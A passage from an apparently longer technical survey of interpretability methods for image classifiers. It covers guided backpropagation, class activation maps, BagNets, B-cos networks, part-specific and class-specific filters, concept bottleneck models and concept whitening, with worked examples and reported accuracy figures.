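| Input to the ReLU on the way up | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Signal arriving from above | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient passes down | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes down | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third value belongs to a unit that was active and lowered the response under study, as the wrong dog's snout did in the experiments of Hesse and colleagues. Guided backpropagation removes this negative influence from the gradient, so the result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes.

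Springenberg and colleagues preferred their method because it produced sharper, cleaner pictures than the deconvnet did, including on a network trained with max pooling. They were judging how plausible the pictures looked, which left open whether the pictures were faithful.

### Sharp pictures from random weights

The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues later suggested that saliency maps often don't show what a network's upper layers do, because the maps barely changed when random numbers replaced the learned weights in those layers.

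In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed mathematically that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input image, largely regardless of the network's decision. They traced this to the ReLU applied in the backward pass and to the filters' small receptive fields.

A rough explanation is that first-layer filters are active mostly where the image contains an edge, and each active filter contributes its own edge pattern at that place during the backward pass. With the plain gradient, the upper layers determine whether each pattern is added or subtracted, so random upper weights turn the picture into noise. With guided backpropagation, only positive signals reach the first layer, so all the patterns are added and the edges of the image reappear regardless of the upper layers' weights.

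Although the deconvnet does not check which units were active, its switches carry similar information about where things are in the image. Consistent with this, Springenberg and colleagues found that its pictures of higher layers were no longer recognizable without switches. The grey-square test can't distinguish a true explanation from a partial copy of the region that activates a unit, because covering that region lowers the unit's activity in either case. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also cite an analysis in which neither method gave the theoretically correct explanation, even for simple linear networks.

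Removing max pooling therefore did not make the explanations faithful. The all-convolutional network is simpler, but guided backpropagation discards part of what it computes. A safer approach is to build the network so that the values in the map must add up to the class score, which means any change in the score also changes the map.

### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, simplified the end of the network. They replaced the fully connected layers, which mix information from all positions, with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map of the top convolutional layer to its mean. A single layer of weights then turns these means into class scores.

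Let fₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), n the number of positions, and wₖ the weight of map k for the class in question. The class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/n) Σᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j) = (1/n) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i, j).

The derivation only swaps the order of the two sums. M is the class activation map, and its average is exactly the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, which changes only the scale, and leave out the bias because it had almost no effect on accuracy.)

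Take two feature maps with weights 1 and −1:

```
f₁          f₂          M = f₁ − f₂
4  0        0  0        4   0
0  0        0  2        0  −2
```

The means of the two maps are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1·1 − 1·0.5 = 0.5. The mean of M is (4 − 2)/4, which is also 0.5. The top left corner of the image supports the class and the bottom right counts against it. To display the map, one enlarges it to the size of the image.

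Swapping the two weights changes M to [[−4, 0], [0, 2]] and the score to −0.5. The map therefore depends on the classifier's weights, whereas a guided backpropagation map may not. Randomizing the weights in earlier layers would also change the map, because it would change the feature maps. Grad-CAM extends the method to other networks by using gradients in place of the weights wₖ, and its maps changed in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

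The new ending cost some accuracy. These are the top-1 errors on ImageNet:

| Network | Original | With global average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |

Adding two convolutional layers brought AlexNet's error back down to 44.9%. Zhou and colleagues put the usual loss of accuracy at 1–2%, which is about right for top-5 error in the first two networks but too low for top-1 error.

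To test whether the maps located the right objects, they drew a box around the largest region where a map exceeded 20% of its maximum. An image counted as correct if one of five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box. GoogLeNet, trained only on class labels, had an error of 42.9% on the test set, or 37.1% with some hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes. When the networks were trained on images with boxes drawn by people, AlexNet's error was 34.2% and GoogLeNet's was 26.7%.

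Average pooling also located objects better than max pooling, with an error of 43.0% on the validation set compared with 45.3% for max pooling. This is probably because a high average requires a response to every informative part of an object, while a high maximum requires a response to only one.

A well-placed box shows that the evidence lies on the object, but if the network relies on the background, a faithful map would fail this test. The map is also exact only for the last step. Each value fₖ(i, j) depends on a large region of the image, so a high value in the top left corner of M may come partly from pixels far from that corner. The map doesn't show how the earlier layers produced fₖ(i, j).

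### Adding up evidence from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) shrank the large receptive fields. Their BagNets are ResNet-50 networks in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters, so each value in the top layer can depend only on a patch of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. A linear classifier computes class scores for every patch, and the network averages these scores over the image.

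BagNets are named after older "bag-of-features" systems, which counted small visual patterns without regard to their position. The best of these systems reached a top-5 accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet. BagNets reached 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. They are slower than an ordinary ResNet-50 (about 155 images per second against 570) because they shrink the feature maps less.

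The heat map of a BagNet consists of the patch scores themselves, so no second procedure has to reconstruct them, and randomizing the weights would change both the map and the prediction. The contributions of separate patches don't interact. If changing one wheel of a bicycle lowers the score by 2 and changing the other lowers it by 3, changing both lowers it by 5, provided no patch contains both changes. An image of five loose wheels would therefore contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

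The highest-scoring patches showed that the BagNets used some unintended shortcuts. They recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with printed T-shirts. In one photograph of a cleaver, the edges of sliced green cucumber produced the answer "Granny Smith".

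Brendel and Bethge then tested whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. They covered the 100 patches of 8×8 pixels that a heat map ranked highest and measured the remaining probability of the predicted class. A lower probability means that the covered pixels mattered more to the prediction. For a standard ResNet-50, the BagNet heat maps left a probability of 0.26 to 0.29, compared with 0.38 to 0.55 for four common methods applied to the ResNet itself. Heat maps from a different network thus identified the important pixels better than methods with full access to the ResNet. For VGG-16 the advantage was smaller, and one of the four methods, DeepLIFT, beat the BagNet with the largest patches.

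VGG-16 was close to a bag of features in other ways too. Its top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled in a way that preserved textures but not overall shapes, and the effects of image changes more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 showed stronger interactions, so a BagNet is a less accurate guide to how they work.

A BagNet shows exactly how evidence from patches adds up. But a deep network still turns the pixels in each patch into scores, and its filters are no easier to interpret than those of any other ResNet.

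### Weights that align with the image

B-cos networks extend an exact explanation through every layer. For any one image, an ordinary ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant, but the weights of that function usually look like noise. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) changed the arithmetic of each unit so that training would make these weights resemble the image.

An ordinary unit computes w·x, the sum of the products of its weights and inputs. A B-cos unit computes

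B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1, cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and B is a number that the designer chooses, often 2. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger B, it responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input.

Take the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5. With weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the maximum for this input. With weights (1, 0), the linear part is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8 for B = 2 and 3 · 0.6² = 1.08 for B = 3. Training rewards a large score for the correct class, which the network can produce only if its weights align with patterns typical of that class. According to *COMIX* (2025), a method for explaining predictions with learned examples, the main departure from conventional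 training is that alignment becomes an aim instead of a by-product.

The network collapses into a single linear map because the cosine factor is just a number once the input is fixed. Layer k multiplies its input aₖ by a matrix W̃ₖ(aₖ), whose rows are the unit-length weights, each scaled by its own factor |cos|ᴮ⁻¹. For L layers,

y = W̃_L(a_L) · … · W̃₂(a₂) · W̃₁(x) · x = W(x)·x.

The network has no biases, so each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the score. Computing the same product only up to an inner layer explains any unit in that layer. In a DenseNet-121, the researchers found units whose weights traced wheels, eyes or faces despite changes in colour, size and pose, and several units that responded to watermarks.

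Randomizing the weights in any layer would change W(x). Guided backpropagation is insensitive to such changes because it deletes negative signals, and B-cos networks have no step that does this. But other sets of weights can reproduce the same score as W(x). In the example with weights (1, 0), input (3, 4) and B = 2, W(x) is (0.6, 0), which gives 0.6·3 + 0·4 = 1.8. The gradient is about (0.98, −0.29), because changing the input also changes the angle, and its product with the input is also 1.8. W(x) assigns the second input no contribution, yet raising that input would lower the output. The linear map shows exactly how the score adds up, but it doesn't predict how the score would respond to a change in the input.

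### What B-cos networks cost and how they did in tests

In the first version, a B-cos VGG-11 reached 69.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 69.0% for the original, while Inception lost 1.9 points. Training and running the networks took up to 60% longer. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) added normalisation layers without biases and tested more architectures. With standard training, ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points and no CNN lost more than 2.0. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, but the two largest came within 1 point of their ordinary versions. With a longer training procedure, ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, but a small ConvNeXt was 5.0 points less accurate than the original.

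Some of the loss in accuracy comes from removing biases. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained without them was 2.4 points less accurate than the B-cos version. But keeping biases would have undermined the explanations. In some small B-cos networks trained with biases, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores, which a map of pixel contributions would not have shown.

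To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues put nine images of different classes into a 3×3 grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the matching image. An even spread would give 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50's own explanations scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients, a common method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The test assumes that a network takes its evidence for a class only from the matching image, so, as Böhle and colleagues note, a map that correctly shows small contributions from the other images loses points.

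On CIFAR-10, the explanations located the evidence better as B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%.

Some networks made up for the missing biases by drawing large positive contributions for every class from the borders of the image. They then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The explanations faithfully highlighted the borders in every image, but this made them hard to understand. Böhle and colleagues kept the explanation method and changed the training targets so that training rewarded evidence against the wrong classes less. The object then provided most of the evidence for its own class.

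### Converting networks that are already trained

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks into B-cos networks. An ordinary network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, apart from a few details. One difference is that B-cos networks take six colour channels (red, green, blue and 1 minus each), because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could never contribute to a score.

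To adapt the first layer, Arya and colleagues replaced each weight w with w/2 for the original channel and −w/2 for its complement. After the usual centring of the data, a colour value s becomes s′ and its complement becomes −s′, so the two terms add up to the old result: (w/2)·s′ + (−w/2)·(−s′) = w·s′. They left the ReLUs in place and did not rescale the weights to length 1, so at this stage the network computes exactly what it did before.

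They then removed the biases, raised B to 2, and trained the network further to recover its accuracy. Converting a DenseNet-121 this way was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos version from scratch to the same accuracy, and converting a vision transformer was 9 times faster. The converted networks were often more accurate than those trained from scratch, and their explanations did about as well in tests. The method also worked on CLIP, which remained competitive at classifying images from datasets it had not been trained on.

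The converted network's linear weights were hard to interpret before this further training, but after one pass through the training data they already resembled those of a B-cos network. The readable explanations therefore describe the retrained network, whose weights and arithmetic differ from the original's. They can't show why the original network made a particular decision, even when both networks give the same answer.

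## Training each filter to represent one object part

B-cos networks show exactly how pixels add up to a score, but their filters need not detect anything people can name. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) added a term to the training loss that pushes each filter towards a single object part. The method needs only the usual class labels, with no annotation of parts such as heads or legs, and training determines which part each filter detects.

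### Templates and the mask

Let x be one filter's feature map after the ReLU, an n×n grid of values that are zero or positive. The method compares x with n² + 1 templates of the same size. There is one positive template T_μ for each position μ, which describes an ideal map for a part located there. Its entries are

tᵢⱼ = τ · max(1 − β·d/n, −1),

where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from (i, j) to μ, τ is a small positive constant, and β is 4. On the 14×14 maps of VGG-16's top convolutional layer, the entries are positive up to three steps from μ and reach −τ at seven. The negative template T⁻ equals −τ everywhere and stands for an image without the part.

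For n = 3 and τ = 1, three of the ten templates are:

```
peak top left         peak in centre        negative
  1   -1/3   -1        -1   -1/3   -1       -1  -1  -1
-1/3   -1    -1       -1/3    1   -1/3      -1  -1  -1
 -1    -1    -1        -1   -1/3   -1       -1  -1  -1
```

The templates serve as masks when the network processes an image:

1. Find the position of the largest value in x.
2. Multiply x, entry by entry, by the positive template for that position.
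3. Replace negative results with zero and pass the rest to the next layer.

Only activity near the peak gets through. The network also does this at test time, always with a positive template because the image's class is not yet known.

### A loss that rewards a single peak

The mask hides stray activity from the next layer but does not directly stop the filter from producing it. That is the job of the loss, which for each filter is minus the mutual information between its feature maps X and the templates T:

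Loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)].

Mutual information measures how much a map reveals about which template it matches. The match itself is

p(x|T) = exp(s(x, T)) / Z_T, with s(x, T) = Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ,

where Z_T is the sum of exp(s) over all training maps and p(x) = Σ_T p(T) p(x|T). With the constants that Zhang and colleagues chose, every template has the same prior probability, 1/(n² + 1).

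They show that the loss can be rewritten as

Loss = −H(T) + H(T′|X) + Σₓ p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺|x),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, T⁺ is the set of positive templates, and T′ is the choice between the negative template and any positive one. H(T) is constant. H(T′|X) is low if each map clearly shows either that the part is present or that it is absent, which pushes the filter to respond to one category and stay silent on the rest. H(T⁺|x) is low if the map clearly matches one position, which pushes the filter to respond in one place.

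Compare two maps:

```
one peak      two peaks
6  0  0       6  0  0
0  0  0       0  0  0
0  0  0       0  0  6
```

The map with one peak scores 6 with the top left template, −2 with the templates for the two adjacent positions, and −6 with all the others. If Z is the same for all positive templates, the top left one gets over 99.9% of the probability, and H(T⁺|x) is about 0.01 bits. In the map with two peaks, the template for either peak scores 6·1 + 6·(−1) = 0. Each of these two templates gets almost 50% of the probability, so H(T⁺|x) is about 1 bit and the loss is higher.

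A silent map scores 0 with every template, so how well it fits each one depends only on Z. No map scores above 0 with the negative template, so that template has the smallest Z and fits the silent map best.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues use an approximate gradient. They assign each filter to the category whose images activate it most on average. For images of that category, the gradient mostly raises the filter's activations near the peak and lowers those further away. For all other images, it lowers every activation. Training combines this gradient with the usual one from the classification error.

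### What the filters learned

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, VGG-16 and two eight-layer networks, VGG-M and VGG-S. In each network, they modified the top convolutional layer, added another layer of the same kind above it, and continued training from ImageNet weights. They trained some networks to distinguish images of one kind of animal from other images, and others to sort animals into six or thirty categories.

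They measured the result in two ways. One, part interpretability, adapts the IoU score from Network Dissection. A filter matches a part in an image if their IoU exceeds 0.2. A filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best part, and the network's score is the mean over its filters. The table gives this score for Pascal-Part, along with accuracy, before and after the change. The bird task is to tell birds from other images, and the last column is for classifying six animals with a softmax.

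| Network | Part interpretability | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, six animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.59% → 95.35% | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 97.34% → 96.03% | 81.93% → 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.24% → 95.82% | 78.15% → 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.91% → 96.51% | 89.71% → 91.60% |

On average, a filter in the converted VGG-16 matched its best-fitting part in 77% of images. The parts were coarse, however, with birds divided only into head, torso, legs and tail.

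Location instability measures how consistently a filter responds to the same spot on the animal. A shoulder detector, for instance, should peak at a fairly constant distance from the head. For each image, the metric divides the distance between the filter's peak and a marked landmark by the image diagonal. The instability is the standard deviation of this normalized distance over the 100 images with the strongest peaks, averaged over landmarks and filters. For VGG-16 on Pascal-Part, it fell from 0.139 to 0.096, or from about 44 to 30 pixels in a 224×224 image. The metric also works for parts without a name, such as half a head. It would not work for a snake, whose head and tail move relative to each other.

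In the single-category tasks, VGG-16 made more than three times as many errors on birds after the change. With six categories, accuracy rose instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make later learning easier, but the converted networks also had an extra layer, which may account for some of the gain.

### How much comes from the mask

The extended journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), adds the missing comparisons. These are the location instabilities for VGG-16 on Pascal-Part, in the added top layer and in the layer below it:

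| Version | Top layer | Layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with an extra layer | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Mask without the loss | 0.094 | 0.134 |
| Mask and loss | 0.096 | 0.126 |

In the top layer, the mask alone does as well as the mask and loss together, probably because this layer receives only what the masks below let through and so has few other places to respond to. In the lower layer, the loss helps slightly.

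The loss has a clearer effect on how concentrated a filter's activity is before masking. When Zhang and colleagues added it, the share of activity within the positive area of the mask rose from 37.0% to 56.6%. The loss also made filters more specific to a category. In a VGG-16 trained with a softmax, filters responded 21 times as strongly to their own category as to others with the loss, and 11 times as strongly without it.

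High part interpretability is harder to attribute to what the filters learned, because the researchers measured it after the mask had removed activity far from the peak. The next layer receives the masked map, so the score does describe what the network uses, but a high score doesn't show that the filter itself learned to respond to only one part.

As with class activation maps, a filter whose response peaks on the head may also use pixels outside the head, because one value in VGG-16's top convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The mask doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only where the filter may respond.

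Both metrics also rely on strong activations. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025), which uses filters to locate points on objects, reports that even filters with one specific pattern are inconsistent, but that this is visible only when weaker activations are included. It therefore keeps only the most active filters for each image.

The method also does not ensure that the filters cover the whole animal. The loss treats each filter separately, so many filters can detect the same part. When Zhang and colleagues named the filters by hand, 75% of those in the horse network detected the torso. In the cat network, 56% detected eyes and another 33% detected the nose and mouth.

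### Assumptions built into the loss

The loss treats a pattern that appears in several places as texture, not as a part. A cat's two eyes therefore need two filters. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that the areas around the eyes are mirror images rather than identical. A zebra's stripes are more of a problem because they are an excellent clue to the class, but a filter that responds to them all over the body has high spatial entropy. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues concede that the method does not suit textures and assumes one object per image.

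It also assumes that categories do not share parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need different filters. More categories therefore require more filters. A layer of 512 filters has about half a filter for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall unless the layer has more filters.

Only high layers can use the loss, because lower layers mostly represent textures. Most layers of a converted network are therefore as hard to interpret as before, so researchers can identify a filter that detects heads without knowing how the network detects them.

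Skip connections in a ResNet cause a different problem because they mix signals from several filters in one channel, so a penalty on that channel no longer acts on a single filter. Zhang and colleagues left residual networks out of their tests for this reason. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) later tried the original method on ResNet-18. Its average accuracy on the single-category Pascal-Part tasks fell by 4.5 points, from 97.77% to 93.30%, while VGG-16 lost 3.3 points and DenseNet-121 lost 1.7. DenseNet-121 also has skip connections, but it stores the skipped signals in separate channels instead of adding them, so its smaller loss fits the explanation, although three networks provide only limited evidence.

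### Filters that serve one class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, dropped the idea of parts and kept the idea that a filter should serve one category, or a few similar ones. Their method learns a table G of gates between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer. During some training epochs, the network multiplies each feature map by the gate for the image's true class, and must classify the image from what remains. The full loss is

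L = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ CE(y, ŷ_G) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g),

where CE is the usual classification error, ŷ is the ordinary prediction, ŷ_G is the prediction with gates, and d is a penalty that applies when the sum of all gates exceeds a limit g. Each filter must have at least one gate fully open, so the penalty closes most of the others. At test time the network runs without gates.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 69.8% with ordinary training. A removal test on CIFAR-10 supports the claim that the filters are specific. After Liang and colleagues removed the filters whose gates were open for planes, the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to them.

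Gates that depend on the true class can reveal it to the network. In a similar design, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, found that this quickly drove the error on the gated path to zero. They therefore choose the filters using a label drawn from the network's own prediction. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the filters for one class cut accuracy from 95.1% to 33.3%, while removing a random group from an ordinary network barely changed it. In the same comparison, the method of Liang and colleagues reached only 83.0%, although they had found no loss of accuracy on this dataset with a smaller ResNet.

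Performance drops more when there are more classes, as the 2019 paper predicted for part filters. *PICNN* lost 3.1 points on a dataset with 100 classes and 6.4 points on one with 200. Elite BackProp, which prepares networks for rule extraction, also associates filters with classes.

A part name is more informative about a filter than a class label is. A filter labeled "plane" supports that class, but it might respond to wings, to an engine or to the sky behind them.

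### Groups of filters for parts and regions

Shen and colleagues objected that the original templates favour small, ball-shaped areas, so a filter cannot represent a long neck or the sky. Their compositional CNN drops the templates and instead sorts the filters of a layer into groups, training the filters in each group to respond to the same thing.

The similarity of filters i and j is sᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ + 1, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images. For groups A₁ to A_K, the loss is

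Loss = −Σₖ (similarity within Aₖ) / (similarity of Aₖ to all filters).

Suppose four filters form two groups of two, and filters in different groups are uncorrelated. If the two filters in a group are also uncorrelated, the similarities within the group sum to 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 and those to the other group sum to 4, so the within-group share is 6/10. If the two filters are perfectly correlated, the share is 8/12. Training raises this share further by making the groups respond in different places. The method alternates between updating the network's weights and regrouping the filters with a standard clustering algorithm.

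Because groups of filters compete, they spread over the image, and some come to represent backgrounds. Shen and colleagues compared how consistently filters matched labelled parts when networks covered the same share of the image. Compositional filters were more consistent than both ordinary filters and those of the 2017 method. They also reduced accuracy less than the 2017 method did on single-category tasks: ResNet-18 reached 96.90% on Pascal-Part, 0.9 points below the ordinary network. But VGG-16 lost its advantage with six animal categories, reaching 87.51% compared with 89.71% for the ordinary network. The researchers did not try larger sets of categories, since each category would get very few filters.

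### Splitting filters after training

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the 2017 method and its compositional successor as its examples of interpretable filters. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) looks instead at what ordinary training produces. It reports that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the units of VGG networks clearer but had little effect in ResNets.

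Another approach splits mixed filters after training. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) divides such a channel into several, each responding to one concept. The method was applied to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the kind of network that the original loss did not suit. It needs class labels and leaves a remainder with no clear meaning.

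*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. For each strong response of a unit, it calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed. It then clusters these contribution patterns and splits the unit into one subunit per cluster. Say a unit has weight 2 on an input for fur, 3 on an input for violin strings, and 1 on an input that matters equally to both clusters. The subunits then have weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5), which add up to the original (2, 3, 1), so the network's output doesn't change.

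The main tests used DINOv2, a vision transformer, and measured how well a single concept predicts a unit's response over all test images. This score rose from 10.5 to 34.1, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The method also applies to 1×1 convolutions, but not yet to larger filters.

However, any division of the weights would add up to the original, and the later layers receive only the total, so the exact sum does not show that these subunits are the right ones. Interventions are a better test. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits linked to a concept, such as cake, in a model that writes captions. When both methods removed the concept from the caption at the same rate, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other things mentioned than suppressing the original units.

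## Layers whose units are named concepts

When filters are each trained to represent one object part, training determines which part, and someone has to name it afterwards. A more direct approach is to choose the names first, such as "black wing" for one unit and "hooked beak" for another, and train each unit on images labelled with that property. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) added the requirement that the network compute the class from these units alone.

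### From image to concepts to class

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The concept encoder g, usually a CNN, turns the image x into k concept scores. The class predictor f, usually a much smaller model, turns those scores into a class:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

To convert an ordinary network, the designer gives one of its layers exactly k units and adds a loss that compares each unit with the labels for its concept. Let c be the true concepts, y the true class, and L_C and L_Y the losses for errors in each. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

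- Independent: fit g by minimising L_C(g(x), c), and separately fit f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The class predictor learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time.
- Sequential: fit g in the same way, freeze it, and then minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The class predictor can now adapt to the encoder's mistakes.
- Joint: minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) for both parts together. With λ near 0 this is ordinary training, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

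They tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the CUB bird photographs. For the X-rays, the model predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, it predicts 112 attributes and then one of 200 species. The X-ray columns show the root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical error size, and the bird columns show the share of wrong answers.

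| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

An ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept accuracy figures come from linear models trained to predict each concept from its layers. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two training methods.

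An error of 3.4% per bird attribute still means almost four wrong attributes per photograph. How much this matters depends on the class predictor. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model checks a Sudoku board through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model rejects a valid board if even one concept is wrong. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 24% of valid boards.

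The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were. An encoder could therefore get the attributes right by recognising the species first, which reverses the intended order.

The bottleneck made the bird models less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. On the test images, the ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so during training an attribute appears against several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any one of them.

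### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose the model detects a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as an image artefact. She can set the bone-spur score to zero, and the class predictor recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It shows how the model's prediction would change, not what would happen to the patient. Swelling, for example, may predict arthritis well without causing it, so correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction even though reducing the swelling would not cure the disease.

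They simulated the radiologist's corrections by copying in the recorded labels. On X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. These results assume that the person making the corrections never makes a mistake.

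Independently trained models gained the most when all the concepts were corrected, because their class predictors had learned from true concepts. Without corrections, they did slightly worse than the others on X-rays.

In a joint X-ray model trained with λ = 0.01, however, replacing every predicted concept with its true value slightly increased the error. The class predictor must have been using information in the concept scores other than the named concepts.

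### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give an inner layer some named units without making the rest of the network depend on them alone. Their module takes the place of a batch normalisation step and does two things:

1. Whitening. Let z be the vector of all channel values at one position of one image. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by a matrix W chosen so that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Every channel then has a variance of 1, and no two channels are correlated.
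2. Rotation. Multiply the result by Qᵀ, where the columns q₁, q₂, … of Q are perpendicular axes of length 1. Training chooses them so that images of concept j have the highest possible average value along qⱼ.

Any rotation leaves the whitened channels uncorrelated, so the designer can choose one that aligns an axis with a concept. Suppose whitened images of aeroplanes average (0.6, 0.8) on two channels. If the new first axis is q₁ = (0.6, 0.8), their average along it is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their average along the perpendicular axis is 0. This rotation matches a unit to a concept, unlike the random rotation in Network Dissection, which destroyed such matches.

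Training minimizes the ordinary classification loss and updates Q every 20 batches. The update uses a separate set of concept images, so the main training images need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues took the concept images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

The next layer receives all the axes, including the many without an assigned concept, so information does not have to pass through the named ones, which is why the method reduces accuracy so little. With three named axes and one extra pass through a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, a ResNet-50 went from 54.7% to 54.9% and a ResNet-18 from 54.5% to 53.9%. But the network may also rely mostly on the unnamed axes. Chen and colleagues accept this and describe the method as shedding light on what a network does without fully explaining its computation.

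Moving the module up through the network shows how a concept develops. In the second layer of a ResNet-18, the images with the highest values on the "aeroplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. By the sixteenth layer, the top images were of aeroplanes. The name of an axis in an early layer therefore identifies the concept the designer intended, but the layer may only be able to represent a colour scheme.

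Whitening separated the concepts well by one measure. The ratio of the similarity between images of different concepts to the similarity between images of the same concept averaged 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with the module. However, uncorrelated axes can still carry information about each other. If one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) whitened a network for handwritten digits and could still predict each of three concepts from any of the axes. They add that the usual purity tests reduce a feature map to one number, while the next layer receives the whole map.

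### Concepts without hand labels

Labelling every image for dozens of concepts is expensive, and few datasets have such labels. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB bird dataset, despite its noisy and missing annotations. Several later methods avoid hand labels by using other models to produce both the list of concepts and the concept scores for each image.

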